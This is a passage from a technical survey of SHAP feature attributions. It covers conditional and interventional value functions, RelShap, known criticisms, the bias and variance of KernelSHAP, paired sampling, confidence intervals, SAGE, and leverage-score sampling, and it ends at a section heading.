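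Janzing and colleagues found the opposite. They too used linear models, on simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements, but the interventional estimates were closer to the correct contributions. However, they defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the interventional SHAP value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues had treated the conditional values as correct. Each group tested how well estimators approximate the definition it preferred, so neither group's experiments can show which definition is better.

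### When no two rows match

Sundararajan and Najmi examine the conditional version when it is computed directly from the data, without a model of the distribution. For each order of the features, the procedure starts with all the rows and averages their outputs. It then adds the features one at a time, each time deleting the rows whose value for that feature differs from x's and averaging again. The change in the average is the feature's contribution in that order.

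Measurements such as blood pressure seldom repeat exactly. If every value in x is unique in the data, only the row for x remains once the first feature joins, so that feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the features that join later get nothing. Each feature is equally likely to come first, so they all receive the same SHAP value, regardless of how the model uses them. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would cause this.

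One can treat nearby values as equal instead. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got different SHAP values. They see no clear way to decide how much to smooth. The Gaussian and copula methods don't need matching rows or a tolerance, but they rely on an assumption about the distribution, and errors in the estimated distribution cause errors in the SHAP values.

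### Inputs that never occur

The interventional version avoids this problem but requires running the model on impossible rows. In the two-feature example, it requires the output for (1, 0), but the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Many models give the same outputs for those two rows but different outputs elsewhere.

| Model | Interventional values of X₁ and X₂ | Conditional values of X₁ and X₂ |
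|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

All three models make the same prediction for every row that can occur, but their interventional values differ greatly. A large coefficient such as the 11 can arise by accident in training, because the third model fits these data exactly as well as the first.

The title of a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee sums up the choice as "True to the model or true to the data?" An engineer checking what a program does with each input needs the interventional values, because only they distinguish these three models. A scientist who uses the model to learn which measurements carry information about an outcome may want the same explanation for all three, which only the conditional values provide.

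Sarpong and Commey describe a model's output far from its training data as extrapolation. An explanation that relies on such outputs may therefore describe behaviour that nobody trained or tested. People can also build models to mislead explanation methods based on altered inputs.

### RelShap

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) removes impossible rows by using rules from the database that the features came from. Its example is a table of loan applicants in which age determines life stage. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, KernelSHAP may keep the age and take the life stage from a 63-year-old, which produces a 35-year-old in the "older" group. KernelSHAP ranks life stage first, with a value of 0.23, while RelShap gives it zero and ranks age first. Both calculations use every coalition and every background row, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference.

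RelShap works in three steps:

1. It collects rules from the structure of the database, from the query that produced the table, and from the table itself. The user reviews them.
2. For each coalition, it adds any features whose values the rules already determine. A coalition of age alone becomes age and life stage.
3. It fills in the remaining features from background data, subject to the rules.

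Two coalitions that become the same in step 2 have the same v, so the model needs to run only once for both. If there are three features and the only rule is that the first determines the second, the eight coalitions have only six different values of v. RelShap can work with KernelSHAP or other estimators because it changes v and leaves the choice of coalitions to the estimator.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a model that depends only on age for every possible applicant, but adds an arbitrary amount, based on life stage, when a row breaks the rule. KernelSHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of its coalitions, and KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age more often as they increased the arbitrary amount. The method of Aas and colleagues broke the rule in 4.8% of coalitions, compared with 5.1% for a method that keeps to an estimated region of plausible data. RelShap never broke the rule and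 always ranked age first.

This test favours RelShap, because the model misbehaves only on rows that RelShap excludes. It shows that exact rules work better than an estimated distribution when the rules are known, but not that a model's behaviour on impossible rows should never count. Janzing and colleagues would dispute that second claim. In their example, each feature determines the other, so RelShap would give 0.25 to both, including the one the model ignores.

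An optional setting also uses the original records. If only one applicant is 35, the age identifies that person, and RelShap fills in the employment status and total spending from the same record. A coalition of age alone then has the same v as the full row. This resembles the problem Sundararajan and Najmi found with unique values, since a feature can get credit for identifying a row even if the model makes little use of it.

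On real datasets, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary estimators produced impossible rows, which break at least one rule, in roughly two-thirds or more of their coalitions. RelShap's weakness is that it treats the rules as correct. In a small table, one column may appear to determine another by coincidence, and the false rule then affects every explanation. Lee and colleagues also have not tested whether people find RelShap's results more useful.

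### What the number means

Other criticisms apply to SHAP whichever rule it uses for absent features. Kumar and others (2020) argue that Shapley values don't suit the purposes people want explanations for, and that fixing their mathematical problems requires further assumptions, such as a causal model. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's SHAP value.

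Two models with a single feature x show why this doesn't follow. The five values of x are equally common.

| x | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first model | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Output of the second model | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Both models have an average output of 8 and return 9 when x is 6, so the SHAP value of x is 1 in each case. Raising x to 7 lowers the first model's output by 3 and raises the second's by 1. The SHAP value compares the output at x = 6 with the average, so it doesn't show what the output would be at 7. The three value functions can't be the cause of the problem, because each model has only one feature and there are no others to keep when it is removed.

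Bilodeau and others (2024) prove that, for sufficiently flexible classes of models, SHAP can do no better than guessing at some questions about how a model behaves when its inputs change. The same holds for every attribution method whose values add up to the prediction and whose values for a sum of two models equal the sum of the values for each. Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing an attribution method means choosing which desirable properties to give up.

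The theorem limits what people can infer from SHAP values, but it doesn't make them wrong as a division of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Someone who wants to know what the model predicts at x = 7 can run it with that value.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) raise a different objection, based on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They show that irrelevant features can receive non-zero SHAP values and that relevant features can receive zero.

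A small model shows both effects. It has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the row to explain is (1, 1).

| Row (x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant. Fixing x₂ at 1 doesn't guarantee that output, and it is unnecessary once x₁ is fixed, so x₂ is irrelevant. Yet the SHAP value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is −0.5. The value for x₁ is 0 because its two contributions cancel. Adding x₁ to the empty coalition lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, while adding it after x₂ raises the average from 0.5 to 1.

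Because the features are independent, switching between the interventional and conditional versions makes no difference here. Changing what v measures does help. If v(S) is the probability that the output stays at 1, the Shapley values become 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Ordinary SHAP values explain how far the output is from its average, so they needn't identify the features that guarantee it. A bank that must tell an applicant which facts were enough for a rejection would need an explanation that does identify them.

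### Discarding features with low average SHAP values

Researchers in biology, medicine and other sciences often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest scores. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that dropping a feature can be a mistake even when its score is exactly zero and computed without estimation error. They study interventional SHAP values, and their example is a function on ring-shaped data.

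The same thing can happen with only four equally common rows.

| Row (x₁, x₂) | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same x₂ and different outputs, so the model must use x₁. But x₁ has a SHAP value of zero in every row, and x₂ gets all the credit. The cause is the model's output on rows that never occur, which is −3 for (1, 1) and (1, 3), 3 for (3, 1) and (3, 3), and 0 for (2, 2). When x₁ = 1 joins the empty coalition, these outputs lower its contribution to −1. When it joins after x₂, its contribution is 1, so the two contributions average to zero.

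Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the score becomes reliable if one also calculates SHAP values for the missing combinations. A feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features take separately if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. They recommend shuffling each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP. In the example, shuffling would produce rows such as (1, 1), where x₁ has a SHAP value of −2, and x₁'s average absolute SHAP value would rise from 0 to about 0.5.

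The guarantee also extends to small scores that aren't exactly zero. A second theorem applies directly to KernelSHAP's output, so it holds even if that output isn't close to the true Shapley values.

A low score after shuffling guarantees that the feature can be dropped safely, but a high score doesn't mean that the feature is necessary. In the first example of this section, x₁ still gets a high score under shuffling, although x₂ always has the same value and could replace it. Shuffling also creates more impossible rows. These are suitable for testing whether a model uses a feature, but they make the average less useful for describing the model's predictions for real cases.

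### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey published their survey in July 2026. It lists ten things a study should report if it relies on feature attributions.

| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output to explain; what counts as a feature; the reference row or background data |
| The method | The value function; how the method chooses coalitions; which properties it satisfies; the budget, random seeds and uncertainty |
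| The evidence | Checks that the explanation depends on what the model has learned; a measure of accuracy or stability; known weaknesses that apply |

The list is a proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. Most of its items would fit into a paragraph. The sample entry for a credit-risk model specifies interventional TreeSHAP, 1,000 reference rows and 14 features, and includes a warning that two of the features, income and debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71.

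The list doesn't prescribe a value function, but elsewhere in the survey Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default for tabular data and discussing conditional values where the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another. They consider dependence on the reference row a fault only if a researcher doesn't state the row or presents the result as the only correct one.

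They also suggest how to proceed when two methods disagree about a prediction. The researcher should first check whether both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and then whether they use the same value function and reference data. If all of these match, the researcher should measure each method's approximation error by comparing its result with one from a run on a larger budget. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

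## The bias, variance and convergence of KernelSHAP (2020 to 2025)

Rerunning KernelSHAP with more sampled coalitions shows whether its estimates have stabilized, but not whether they have converged to the Shapley values. In 2019, Merrick and Taly wrote that they knew of no proof that regression on sampled coalitions gives an estimator of the Shapley values, biased or unbiased. In their tests, KernelSHAP worked well even with a small fraction of the coalitions, and they saw no sign of bias in the errors. The missing proof still mattered because their formula for confidence intervals around SHAP values assumes an unbiased estimator.

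Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the Shapley values as the number of samples grows. They could not determine whether it is biased at a fixed number of samples. To find out how much any bias might matter, they built a provably unbiased version and compared the two.

### Two estimators from one formula

KernelSHAP's formula combines a matrix A, which records how often features appear together in the sample, with a vector b, built from the sampled values of v. Both are correct on average, but the solution multiplies b by the inverse of A, and averaging inverses generally gives a different result from inverting the average. For example, 1 and 3 average 2, but their inverses average 2/3, not 1/2. A and b also depend on the same random draws, which makes the product even harder to analyse.

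The expected value of the matrix doesn't depend on the model, so a program can calculate it without sampling. The Shapley kernel gives a coalition and its complement the same weight, so each feature appears in half of the draws on average, and every diagonal entry is 1/2. Every other entry equals a number q that depends only on the number of features. For three features, q is 1/6.

*Unbiased KernelSHAP* uses this exact matrix and estimates only b. The solution is then a fixed linear function of b, so if b is right on average, the estimates are too. Because the matrix has such a regular form, the formula simplifies to

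φᵢ = [ v(all) − v(none) ] / n + (bᵢ − b̄) / (1/2 − q)

where b̄ is the average of the entries of b. In the running example this is 5 + 3(bᵢ − b̄). All six coalitions are equally likely, and a single draw gives these estimates:

| Coalition drawn | v | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| AB | 12 | 17 | 17 | −19 |
| AC | 7 | 12 | −9 | 12 |
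| BC | 5 | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The average estimates equal the Shapley values, consistent with the proof. But although C adds 3 to every coalition it joins, and so has a Shapley value of 3, its individual estimates range from −19 to 12.

### Why the unbiased version is less accurate

KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values for a model without interactions. It estimates a matrix and a vector from the same sampled coalitions, and for such a model the vector equals the matrix times the Shapley values, so multiplying the vector by the inverse of the matrix recovers them. If a feature appears in too many of the sampled coalitions, this affects both the matrix and the vector, and the effects cancel. Unbiased KernelSHAP uses the exact matrix instead of the sampled one, so the effect on the vector no longer cancels and causes error in the estimates.

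With interactions, the cancellation is only partial. In their 2025 paper on paired sampling, Mayer and Wüthrich derive KernelSHAP's variance for large samples and show that it depends on the squared gaps between v(S) and the fitted function. Covert and Lee's corresponding formula for the unbiased version depends on v(S) itself, which is usually much larger than the gap. These are the variances for the running example, to be divided by the number of draws:

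| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 57.7 | 67.7 | 113.7 |

The unbiased version needs between 4 and 19 times as many draws for the same accuracy. Like that of maximum sample reuse, its variance also grows when v is large. Adding 100 to every model output raises the variance for C from 114 to about 22,700. Subtracting the reference output from every v(S) before averaging would prevent this, but Covert and Lee's formula subtracts it only afterward, when the noise is already in b.

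### Bias and variance on real data

Covert and Lee measured the bias and variance of two estimators by running each 250 times on one prediction from a census income model. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both. KernelSHAP had virtually no bias, and its variance was far lower than the other estimator's.

They repeated the test on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 256 draws per run and 100 runs per prediction. On the census data, the average variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased version and 0.0007 for KernelSHAP. The measured squared bias was 0.0002 for the unbiased version and zero to four decimal places for KernelSHAP. The 0.0002 reflects sampling error, because the average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of a single run, and a hundredth of 0.0208 is about 0.0002.

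A further comparison covers four datasets and includes a variant of each estimator that evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement. The figures are the number of samples each estimator needs to reach a given error, relative to KernelSHAP with complements:

| | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
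| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are ratios of variances, which Covert and Lee calculated from 100 runs of 2,048 samples on each of 100 predictions. They don't state whether a coalition and its complement count as one sample or two, but their pseudocode counts a pair as one. If they counted the same way in the table, each paired sample takes two model evaluations, and for the same number of evaluations the average advantage of paired KernelSHAP over ordinary KernelSHAP would be about 4.5 times instead of the 9 they report. On the breast cancer data, the advantage would nearly disappear. The comparison between KernelSHAP and the unbiased version isn't affected, since neither uses pairs in the first and third rows.

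On this evidence, a user who wants accurate SHAP values should accept the possible bias. Witter and colleagues note that attempts to remove the bias from regression-based estimates have generally increased the variance greatly. According to *ShaplEIG* (2026), accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance is common in Shapley estimation, and KernelSHAP is an example.

Mayer and Wüthrich conclude that KernelSHAP isn't unbiased, because some samples leave the regression without a unique solution and therefore without an estimate to average. In the running example, this happens if every draw is the same coalition or its complement, which has a chance of 1 in 3 for two draws and about 1 in 20,000 for ten. They don't show that the estimates are wrong on average when a unique solution exists. With two draws from the running example, the estimates from samples that have a unique solution average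 exactly 7, 5 and 3.

### Evaluating coalitions with their complements

Paired sampling works because a coalition and its complement give two estimates of what the same features contribute. In the running example, A alone has a value of 4, which is one estimate of A's contribution. Its complement, BC, has a value of 5, which leaves 10 of the total of 15 for A. The regression averages the two estimates and gives A its Shapley value of 7.

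A second pair, B with AC, gives estimates of 2 and 8 for B, which average 5. Subtracting the values for A and B from the total of 15 leaves 3 for C. These four coalitions give all three Shapley values exactly. The unpaired sample of A, B, C and AB, also four coalitions, gave 6.4, 4.4 and 4.2.

The interaction between A and B contributes nothing to v(A) and its full 6 to the difference between v(ABC) and v(BC), so averaging the two gives A half of it. The same happens for any two-way interaction between a feature in the coalition and one outside it. An interaction entirely within the coalition counts fully in both quantities, and one entirely outside counts in neither. After averaging, no interactions remain, so the regression can fit the function exactly with a sum of separate feature terms.

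A three-way interaction breaks this. If the model also contains 6abc, the prediction rises to 21. Each feature should get a third of the extra 6, so the Shapley values are 9, 7 and 5. The same two pairs now give different answers:

| Pair | First view | Second view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with BC | A is worth 4 | A is worth 21 − 5 = 16 | 10 |
| B with AC | B is worth 2 | B is worth 21 − 7 = 14 | 8 |
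| Remainder for C | | | 21 − 18 = 3 |

A and B each receive half of the new interaction when they should receive a third, and C receives none of it. The third pair, C with AB, gives estimates of 3 and 9 for C, which average 6. The three averages add up to 24, so the regression lowers each by 1 to bring the total to 21, giving 9, 7 and 5.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove the general result for models whose interactions involve at most two features. Any n − 1 coalitions and their complements give exact Shapley values, provided the coalitions are different enough to determine a unique solution. For 20 features, this means evaluating 38 coalitions plus the empty and full ones, the same number as when following one feature order and its reverse. Later work explains the result by showing that paired sampling is equivalent to a regression that includes all two-way interactions.

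Unlike with forward and backward orders, errors in paired KernelSHAP can spread from one group of interacting features to another. With 100 pairs in Mayer and Wüthrich's five-feature example, described earlier, KernelSHAP estimated the first feature's value as −0.859 instead of −0.815, even though that feature interacts only with the second.

### What the theory says about pairing

Covert and Lee prove that pairing reduces the variance of unbiased KernelSHAP for the same number of evaluations if v meets a certain condition. This condition may fail, but they add that a weaker version holds for every v and implies a lower variance for each Shapley value separately. That implication is wrong because the weaker condition concerns the entries of b, while the estimates depend on differences between those entries.

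The model 4a + 2b + 3c − 4.5 is a counterexample. Drawing the coalition A gives estimates of 2, 3.5 and 3.5, and so does drawing its complement, BC. The coalitions in each of the other two pairs also give the same estimates as each other, so evaluating the complement adds no information and doubles the variance for a given number of evaluations.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance of KernelSHAP itself, but they compare a number of pairs with the same number of single coalitions, so the pairs use twice as many evaluations. Pairing saves computation only if it cuts the variance by more than half, and it doesn't always do so. Suppose a model with features A, B and C returns 2 when an odd number of them is present and 0 otherwise. Adding A to the empty coalition raises the output by 2, and so does adding A to BC. Half of the evaluations are therefore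 wasted, because the second coalition in each pair gives the same information as the first.

Models like this are contrived. Pairing performs badly when the errors come from parts of v that change sign between a coalition and its complement, and well when most of the interactions involve two features. The gains in Covert and Lee's experiments suggest that most of their models had mainly two-feature interactions.

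The same 2025 paper shows that, in large samples, KernelSHAP's estimates follow a normal distribution around the Shapley values, with variance proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of draws. Covert and Lee had conjectured this rate after finding that the variance times m stayed roughly constant in their experiments.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on a four-feature function, with sample sizes from 256 to 65,536 and 1,000 runs at each size. The predicted standard deviations were already accurate at 256 draws. But a four-feature function has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so even the smallest sample contained each coalition many times. The test is therefore weak evidence of the formula's accuracy for 256 draws from the million coalitions of a 20-feature model. The theorem applies as m grows without limit and gives no guarantee for any particular m. Estimators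 based on leverage scores later provided such guarantees.

With ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich also compared paired KernelSHAP with sampling feature orders run forward and backward. One pair of orders gave more accurate estimates than one pair of coalitions, but it used 20 evaluations instead of 2. For the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

### Confidence intervals and when to stop

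Because the variance falls as 1/m, a program can estimate it while KernelSHAP is running. Covert and Lee's procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the draws into batches of k coalitions.
2. Solve the regression separately for each batch, as well as for all the draws together.
3. Measure the variance between the batch estimates for each feature.
4. Multiply it by k/m to get the variance of the full estimate.

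The batches reuse values of v that the program has already computed, so they add almost nothing to the running time. In the running example with batches of 100, A's estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.39. After 2,000 draws, the standard deviation of the full estimate is 0.39 × √(100/2,000), or 0.087, and the 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 0.17. Unbiased KernelSHAP does not need batches, because its variance can be calculated directly from the spread of the values that make up b.

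The *stopping rule* ends sampling when the largest standard deviation of any feature's estimate is less than a fraction t, such as 0.01, of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values. In the running example, the gap is 7 − 3 = 4, so with t = 0.01 the largest standard deviation must fall below 0.04.

The same quantities give a forecast of the total number of draws:

draws needed = largest variance per draw / (t × gap)²

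For KernelSHAP, this is 15 / 0.04², or 9,375 draws. Unbiased KernelSHAP would need about 71,000. Halving the threshold quadruples both numbers. In Covert and Lee's experiments, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as sampling continued.

The rule works best when some features clearly matter more than others. If all the SHAP values are equal, as in a model that consists only of the term 6abc, the gap between the estimates is just sampling noise. The gap then shrinks as fast as the standard deviation, so the program may never stop. A user who needs the values to a known precision could set a limit on the standard deviation instead.

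The intervals also assume that each draw is independent and may repeat an earlier one. With few features, this assumption makes them greatly overstate the uncertainty. The running example has only six coalitions to sample, so no uncertainty remains after each has been evaluated once, yet the formula still requires 9,375 draws. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes drawing each coalition at most once and estimating the variance with finite-population bootstrap methods, which resample the data already collected. The resulting Shapley value estimates are about as accurate as those of the improved KernelSHAP in the R package shapr, so the main benefit is the variance estimate.

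Intervals of this kind do not account for the choice of background rows. Merrick and Taly use a model of bicycle hire to show how much this choice can matter. The 95% interval for the effect of the hour on one prediction ran from −36 to 15 with 100 background rows, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. A program could evaluate every coalition with the same 100 rows and report no sampling error, even though another 100 rows might reverse the sign of the hour's effect.

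### Better weights for the sampled coalitions

Many implementations of KernelSHAP draw coalitions until they have a fixed number of different ones, then weight each by how often it was drawn. If one coalition was drawn five times and another of the same size once, the regression gives the first five times the weight. The difference is sampling noise, because the Shapley kernel gives both coalitions equal weight and running the model again on the same coalition adds no information.

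Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace the count with its expected value for a coalition that has come up at least once. If p is the probability of drawing coalition S and L is the number of draws, the expected count is Lp, and the chance of at least one appearance is 1 − (1 − p)^L. The new weight is therefore proportional to

p / [ 1 − (1 − p)^L ]

The Shapley kernel alone would give the wrong weights, because the sampled coalitions also have to represent those that weren't sampled. With ten features, the probability of drawing a particular one-feature coalition is 0.0196, and that of drawing a particular five-feature coalition is 0.00028, which is 70 times smaller. Over 100 draws, their expected counts, given that each has appeared, are 2.28 and 1.01, so the one-feature coalition should get a little over twice the weight, not 70 times. As L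 grows and every coalition becomes almost certain to appear, the weights approach those of the kernel. For paired sampling, the formula uses 2p and L/2 in the denominator, since each draw adds two coalitions.

Olsen and Jullum also found an inconsistency in version 0.46.0 of the SHAP package, the latest version as of February 2025. When the number of features is even, the package doesn't pair coalitions that contain exactly half of the features. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. Pairing these coalitions too improved the estimates in their simulations.

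They compared the methods on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on a red wine dataset with 11 features, using the conditional value function. For each prediction they evaluated every coalition, so they could measure the error against the Shapley values computed from the full set. Their best method combines the new weights, full pairing and the package's practice of including the smallest and largest coalitions without sampling.

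| Compared with | Reduction in coalitions for the same error |
|---|---|
| Unpaired sampling, weights by count | 50% to 95% |
| Paired sampling, weights by count | 25% to 50% |
| The SHAP package's method | 5% to 50% |

The reduction in computation is most useful under the conditional value function, where each coalition may require its own estimate of a distribution. But the weights don't depend on how v fills in the absent features, and they require no extra model runs.

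The number of coalitions needed can still be large. For the wine data, the average absolute SHAP value was about 0.04, and reducing the average error to 0.003 took about 800 of the 2,048 coalitions. For the 20-feature linear model, Olsen and Jullum needed between 2,000 and 300,000 coalitions to reach what they considered satisfactory accuracy, needing more when the features were strongly correlated. The evidence for the weights is entirely experimental, and it is still unknown whether they are the best possible.

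The package includes all coalitions of a given size only when the budget is large enough that random sampling would be expected to draw each of them at least once, even if a smaller budget could cover them. With ten features, it includes all coalitions of one or nine features at budgets of 52 or more, and all those of two or eight at 268 or more. The error drops sharply at 268, so it is worth raising a budget that falls slightly below such a threshold.

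### Estimating importance for a whole dataset

The regression can also estimate *SAGE* values, which measure how much each feature improves a model's accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). Its value function is the negative of the model's average loss when it predicts using only the features in S. Because of the efficiency property, the SAGE values add up to the total improvement over a prediction that uses no features, which *iSAGE* (2023) describes as the gain over predicting the mean.

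*Shapley Effects*, an earlier method, measures how sensitive the model's output is to each feature, without needing labels. Its value function v(S) is the variance of the average prediction given the features in S, and the resulting Shapley values add up to the variance of the model's output. Covert and Lee show that, apart from a constant, SAGE with squared error would use the same value function if the model's full predictions replaced the labels.

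Covert and Lee estimate either by drawing a coalition and a data row together. They compute the loss for that row with that coalition and use the result in the regression in place of v(S). Each result is noisy but correct on average, and least squares averages the noise over the draws. Only the empty and full coalitions need the whole dataset. Running KernelSHAP with v computed over the whole dataset would instead require a pass through every row for each coalition. Calculating SHAP values of the loss for each row separately and averaging them would require explaining every prediction.

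For example, suppose the three rows from the start, (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), have labels equal to the model's outputs of 15, 7 and 5, and absent features are set to zero. With no features, the squared errors are 225, 49 and 25. With A and B present, the model returns 12, 4 and 2, each 3 too low, so every squared error is 9. The coalition AB therefore reduces the squared error by 216, 40 and 16, or 90.7 on average. One draw returns one of these three reductions and takes a third of the work. The SAGE values are 45.3 for A, 25.3 for B and 29.0 for C, which add up to the total improvement of 99.7.

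The SAGE values rank the features in the same order as the mean absolute SHAP values, but only because this model makes no errors. A feature that moves predictions away from the labels can have a negative SAGE value, whereas its mean absolute SHAP value is never negative.

Covert and Lee tested the method on SAGE values for a breast cancer classifier with 100 genes and on Shapley Effects for the bank marketing model. Estimators that computed v over the whole dataset were too slow to finish. Drawing rows and coalitions together was much faster, but within the number of samples shown, only the versions that also paired coalitions with their complements converged on both datasets. For SAGE, the unbiased version with pairing was slightly faster than KernelSHAP with pairing, the reverse of the result for individual predictions. This is probably because differences between rows add noise that KernelSHAP's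 regression can't cancel, so its usual advantage matters less. The paper's pseudocode correctly averages over the draws, but the formula for b in its main text multiplies their sum by 1/2.

These experiments used the interventional value function to fill in absent features, although SAGE and Shapley Effects are defined with the conditional one. As with individual predictions, the conditional version can credit features the model doesn't use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that most features then have nonzero SAGE values, so the list of important features can become too long to be useful.

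## Leverage scores and accuracy guarantees (2024 to 2026)

Covert and Lee's proof of consistency and Mayer and Wüthrich's variance formula both describe KernelSHAP as the number of samples goes to infinity. Neither bounds the error for a fixed number of samples, such as 500 coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, knew of no strong guarantee of this kind for KernelSHAP with fewer than all 2ⁿ coalitions. They also considered its sampling probabilities a heuristic. They replaced them with probabilities based on leverage scores and proved an error bound for the resulting method, Leverage SHAP.

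### Leverage scores in a small regression

A *leverage score* measures how much one row of a regression can influence the fit. It is how much the row's fitted value rises when its observed value rises by 1 and the other observations stay the same.

Suppose a dataset contains three measurements of an unknown number a and one measurement of another unknown number b. Least squares sets a to the average of its three measurements, so raising one of them by 1 raises its fitted value by 1/3. It sets b to its only measurement, so raising that measurement by 1 raises its fitted value by 1. These increases are the leverage scores: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. They add up to 2, the number of unknowns.

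Leverage scores matter when the regression can use only some of the rows. Four random draws with equal probabilities miss the fourth row 32% of the time, and then the sample contains no information about b. If rows are drawn in proportion to leverage, each draw has a 50% chance of picking the fourth row, so four draws miss it only 6% of the time. The fit divides each sampled row's weight by the probability of drawing it, so that the regression still estimates the same answer.

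If X is the table of rows and x is one of them, the leverage score is

ℓ = x (XᵀX)⁺ xᵀ

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that also works when the rows leave some unknowns undetermined. The formula doesn't involve the observed values, so a program can choose coalitions by leverage before it runs the model. But KernelSHAP's regression has 2ⁿ − 2 rows, and computing their scores one by one would defeat the purpose of sampling. Musco and Witter found a formula that avoids this.

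### Deriving the scores for coalitions

The standard definition of leverage applies to regressions without constraints, but KernelSHAP's values must add up to v(all) − v(none). Musco and Witter remove the constraint by giving every feature an equal share of the total and estimating only how far each value is from that share. In the running example, the share is 5, and the values of 7, 5 and 3 become deviations of 2, 0 and −2.

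The deviations must add up to zero. To enforce this, Musco and Witter subtract each row's average from its entries, an operation called a *projection*. The row for coalition A changes from (1, 0, 0) to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Adding the same number to every deviation then doesn't change the fit, so the regression can run without a constraint and return the solution whose deviations add up to zero.

Dropping the constant factor n − 1 from the Shapley kernel doesn't affect the leverage scores, so let w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)].

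1. Multiply each row by the square root of its weight. Before the projection, the entry of XᵀX for features i and j is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both, which is the same for every pair.
2. Each diagonal entry is larger than this by the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. For any one size, these weights add up to 1/[n(n − 1)], so over all n − 1 sizes they add up to 1/n.
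3. The projection removes the part that all the entries have in common. What remains is the projection matrix divided by n, and its pseudo-inverse multiplies any projected row by n.
4. The leverage score is therefore n × w(s) times the squared length of the projected row before weighting. That row has s entries of 1 − s/n and n − s entries of −s/n, so its squared length is s(n − s)/n.

The factors n and s(n − s) cancel, which leaves

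ℓ = 1 / C(n, s)

A coalition's leverage score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size. With three features, each of the six coalitions has a score of 1/3. The scores add up to 2 rather than 3 because the Shapley values have a known total, so any two of them determine the third.

### How the sampling changes

Since the scores for each size add up to 1, sampling by leverage gives every size the same probability, and every coalition within a size the same probability. These are the probabilities for ten features:

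| Coalition size | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9, each | 19.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 or 8, each | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 or 7, each | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| 4 or 6, each | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 11.1% |

The Shapley kernel gives middle-sized coalitions low weight in the regression, but their rows have larger norms because many features are included and many are excluded. KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities based only on the weight, while leverage scores account for both the weight and the row norm.

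The two sampling rules are identical with three features and differ more as the number of features grows. With 100 features, KernelSHAP draws 19.5% of its samples from the 200 coalitions that contain 1 or 99 features, while Leverage SHAP draws 2% from them.

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both estimate Shapley values because the weights in their regressions correct for how they sample coalitions. KernelSHAP gives every draw the same weight, while Leverage SHAP weights a draw containing s of the n features in proportion to 1/[s(n − s)]. With ten features, a one-feature coalition therefore gets 2.8 times the weight of a five-feature coalition.

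### The Leverage SHAP algorithm

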